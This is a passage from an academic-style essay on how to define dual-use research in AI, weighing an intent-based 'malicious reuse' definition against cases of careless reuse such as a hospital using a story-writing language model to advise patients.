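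Righetti and Boulanin draw a similar line when they discuss hackers who could take over insecure robots. They attribute this problem to developers who neglect security, and say it is not really one of dual use. Under the malicious-reuse definition, developers can't excuse poor work as dual use when nobody acted maliciously, but they could when a criminal has exploited it. A hacker who steers a delivery robot into a crowd is maliciously reusing something that its developer made in good faith, so the case would probably count as dual use, and a negligent developer could blame the hacker.

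### The case against it

Intent is hard to prove. A police officer who unmasks a blogger may believe the blogger is dangerous, or may only claim to. Courts infer intent from what people wrote, bought and did, and Hähnel is right that hidden purposes can become visible. But conference reviewers and university committees lack a court's powers to obtain evidence. Intent is hardest to prove when the reuser is a government, which can keep its records secret and may also control the courts.

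At the time of review, a committee usually has no reuser yet whose intent it could examine. Kaffee and colleagues could answer that their definition describes what researchers should try to prevent, and that their checklist deals with prevention. That is a fair reply, but the checklist then has to work without the reuser's intent, which is what distinguishes their definition from the others.

A definition that requires harmful intent excludes careless reuse. Suppose a developer releases a language model for writing stories, with a warning against medical use, and a hospital lets it advise patients because it is cheap. One of van Miltenburg's respondents pointed to research on the safety of language models, where the worst outcome in medicine is that patients die after poorly informed decisions. The hospital meant no harm, so this is not dual use as Kaffee and colleagues define it. Any harm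 to patients would be unintended, like the harm from a translation program's mistakes about gender.

Yet the two problems call for different remedies. The developer of the translation program can improve its training data. The developer of the story-writing model may have nothing to repair, and needs to influence how other people use it, through a licence, a check on customers or a limit on what the model will answer. An intent test is a good guide to who deserves blame, but here it separates these users from a fraudster, even though a developer would have to restrain both in much the same way.

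One possible fix is to treat harm that a reuser foresaw, or should have foreseen, as intended. Hähnel mentions a classification of intentions in which foreseeable results can count among a person's goals, and notes that the law treats researchers' disregard of foreseeable harm as the offence of negligence. With this fix, the hospital's managers would be responsible for a misuse. But so would the publisher who foresaw that an illustrator would lose income, unless the rule covered only people who had failed to take proper care.

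A rule about proper care needs a standard for judging that care. A court or a committee could judge the hospital managers' decision by professional standards, but few comparable standards exist for a hobbyist who downloads the same model and lets strangers ask it about their symptoms.
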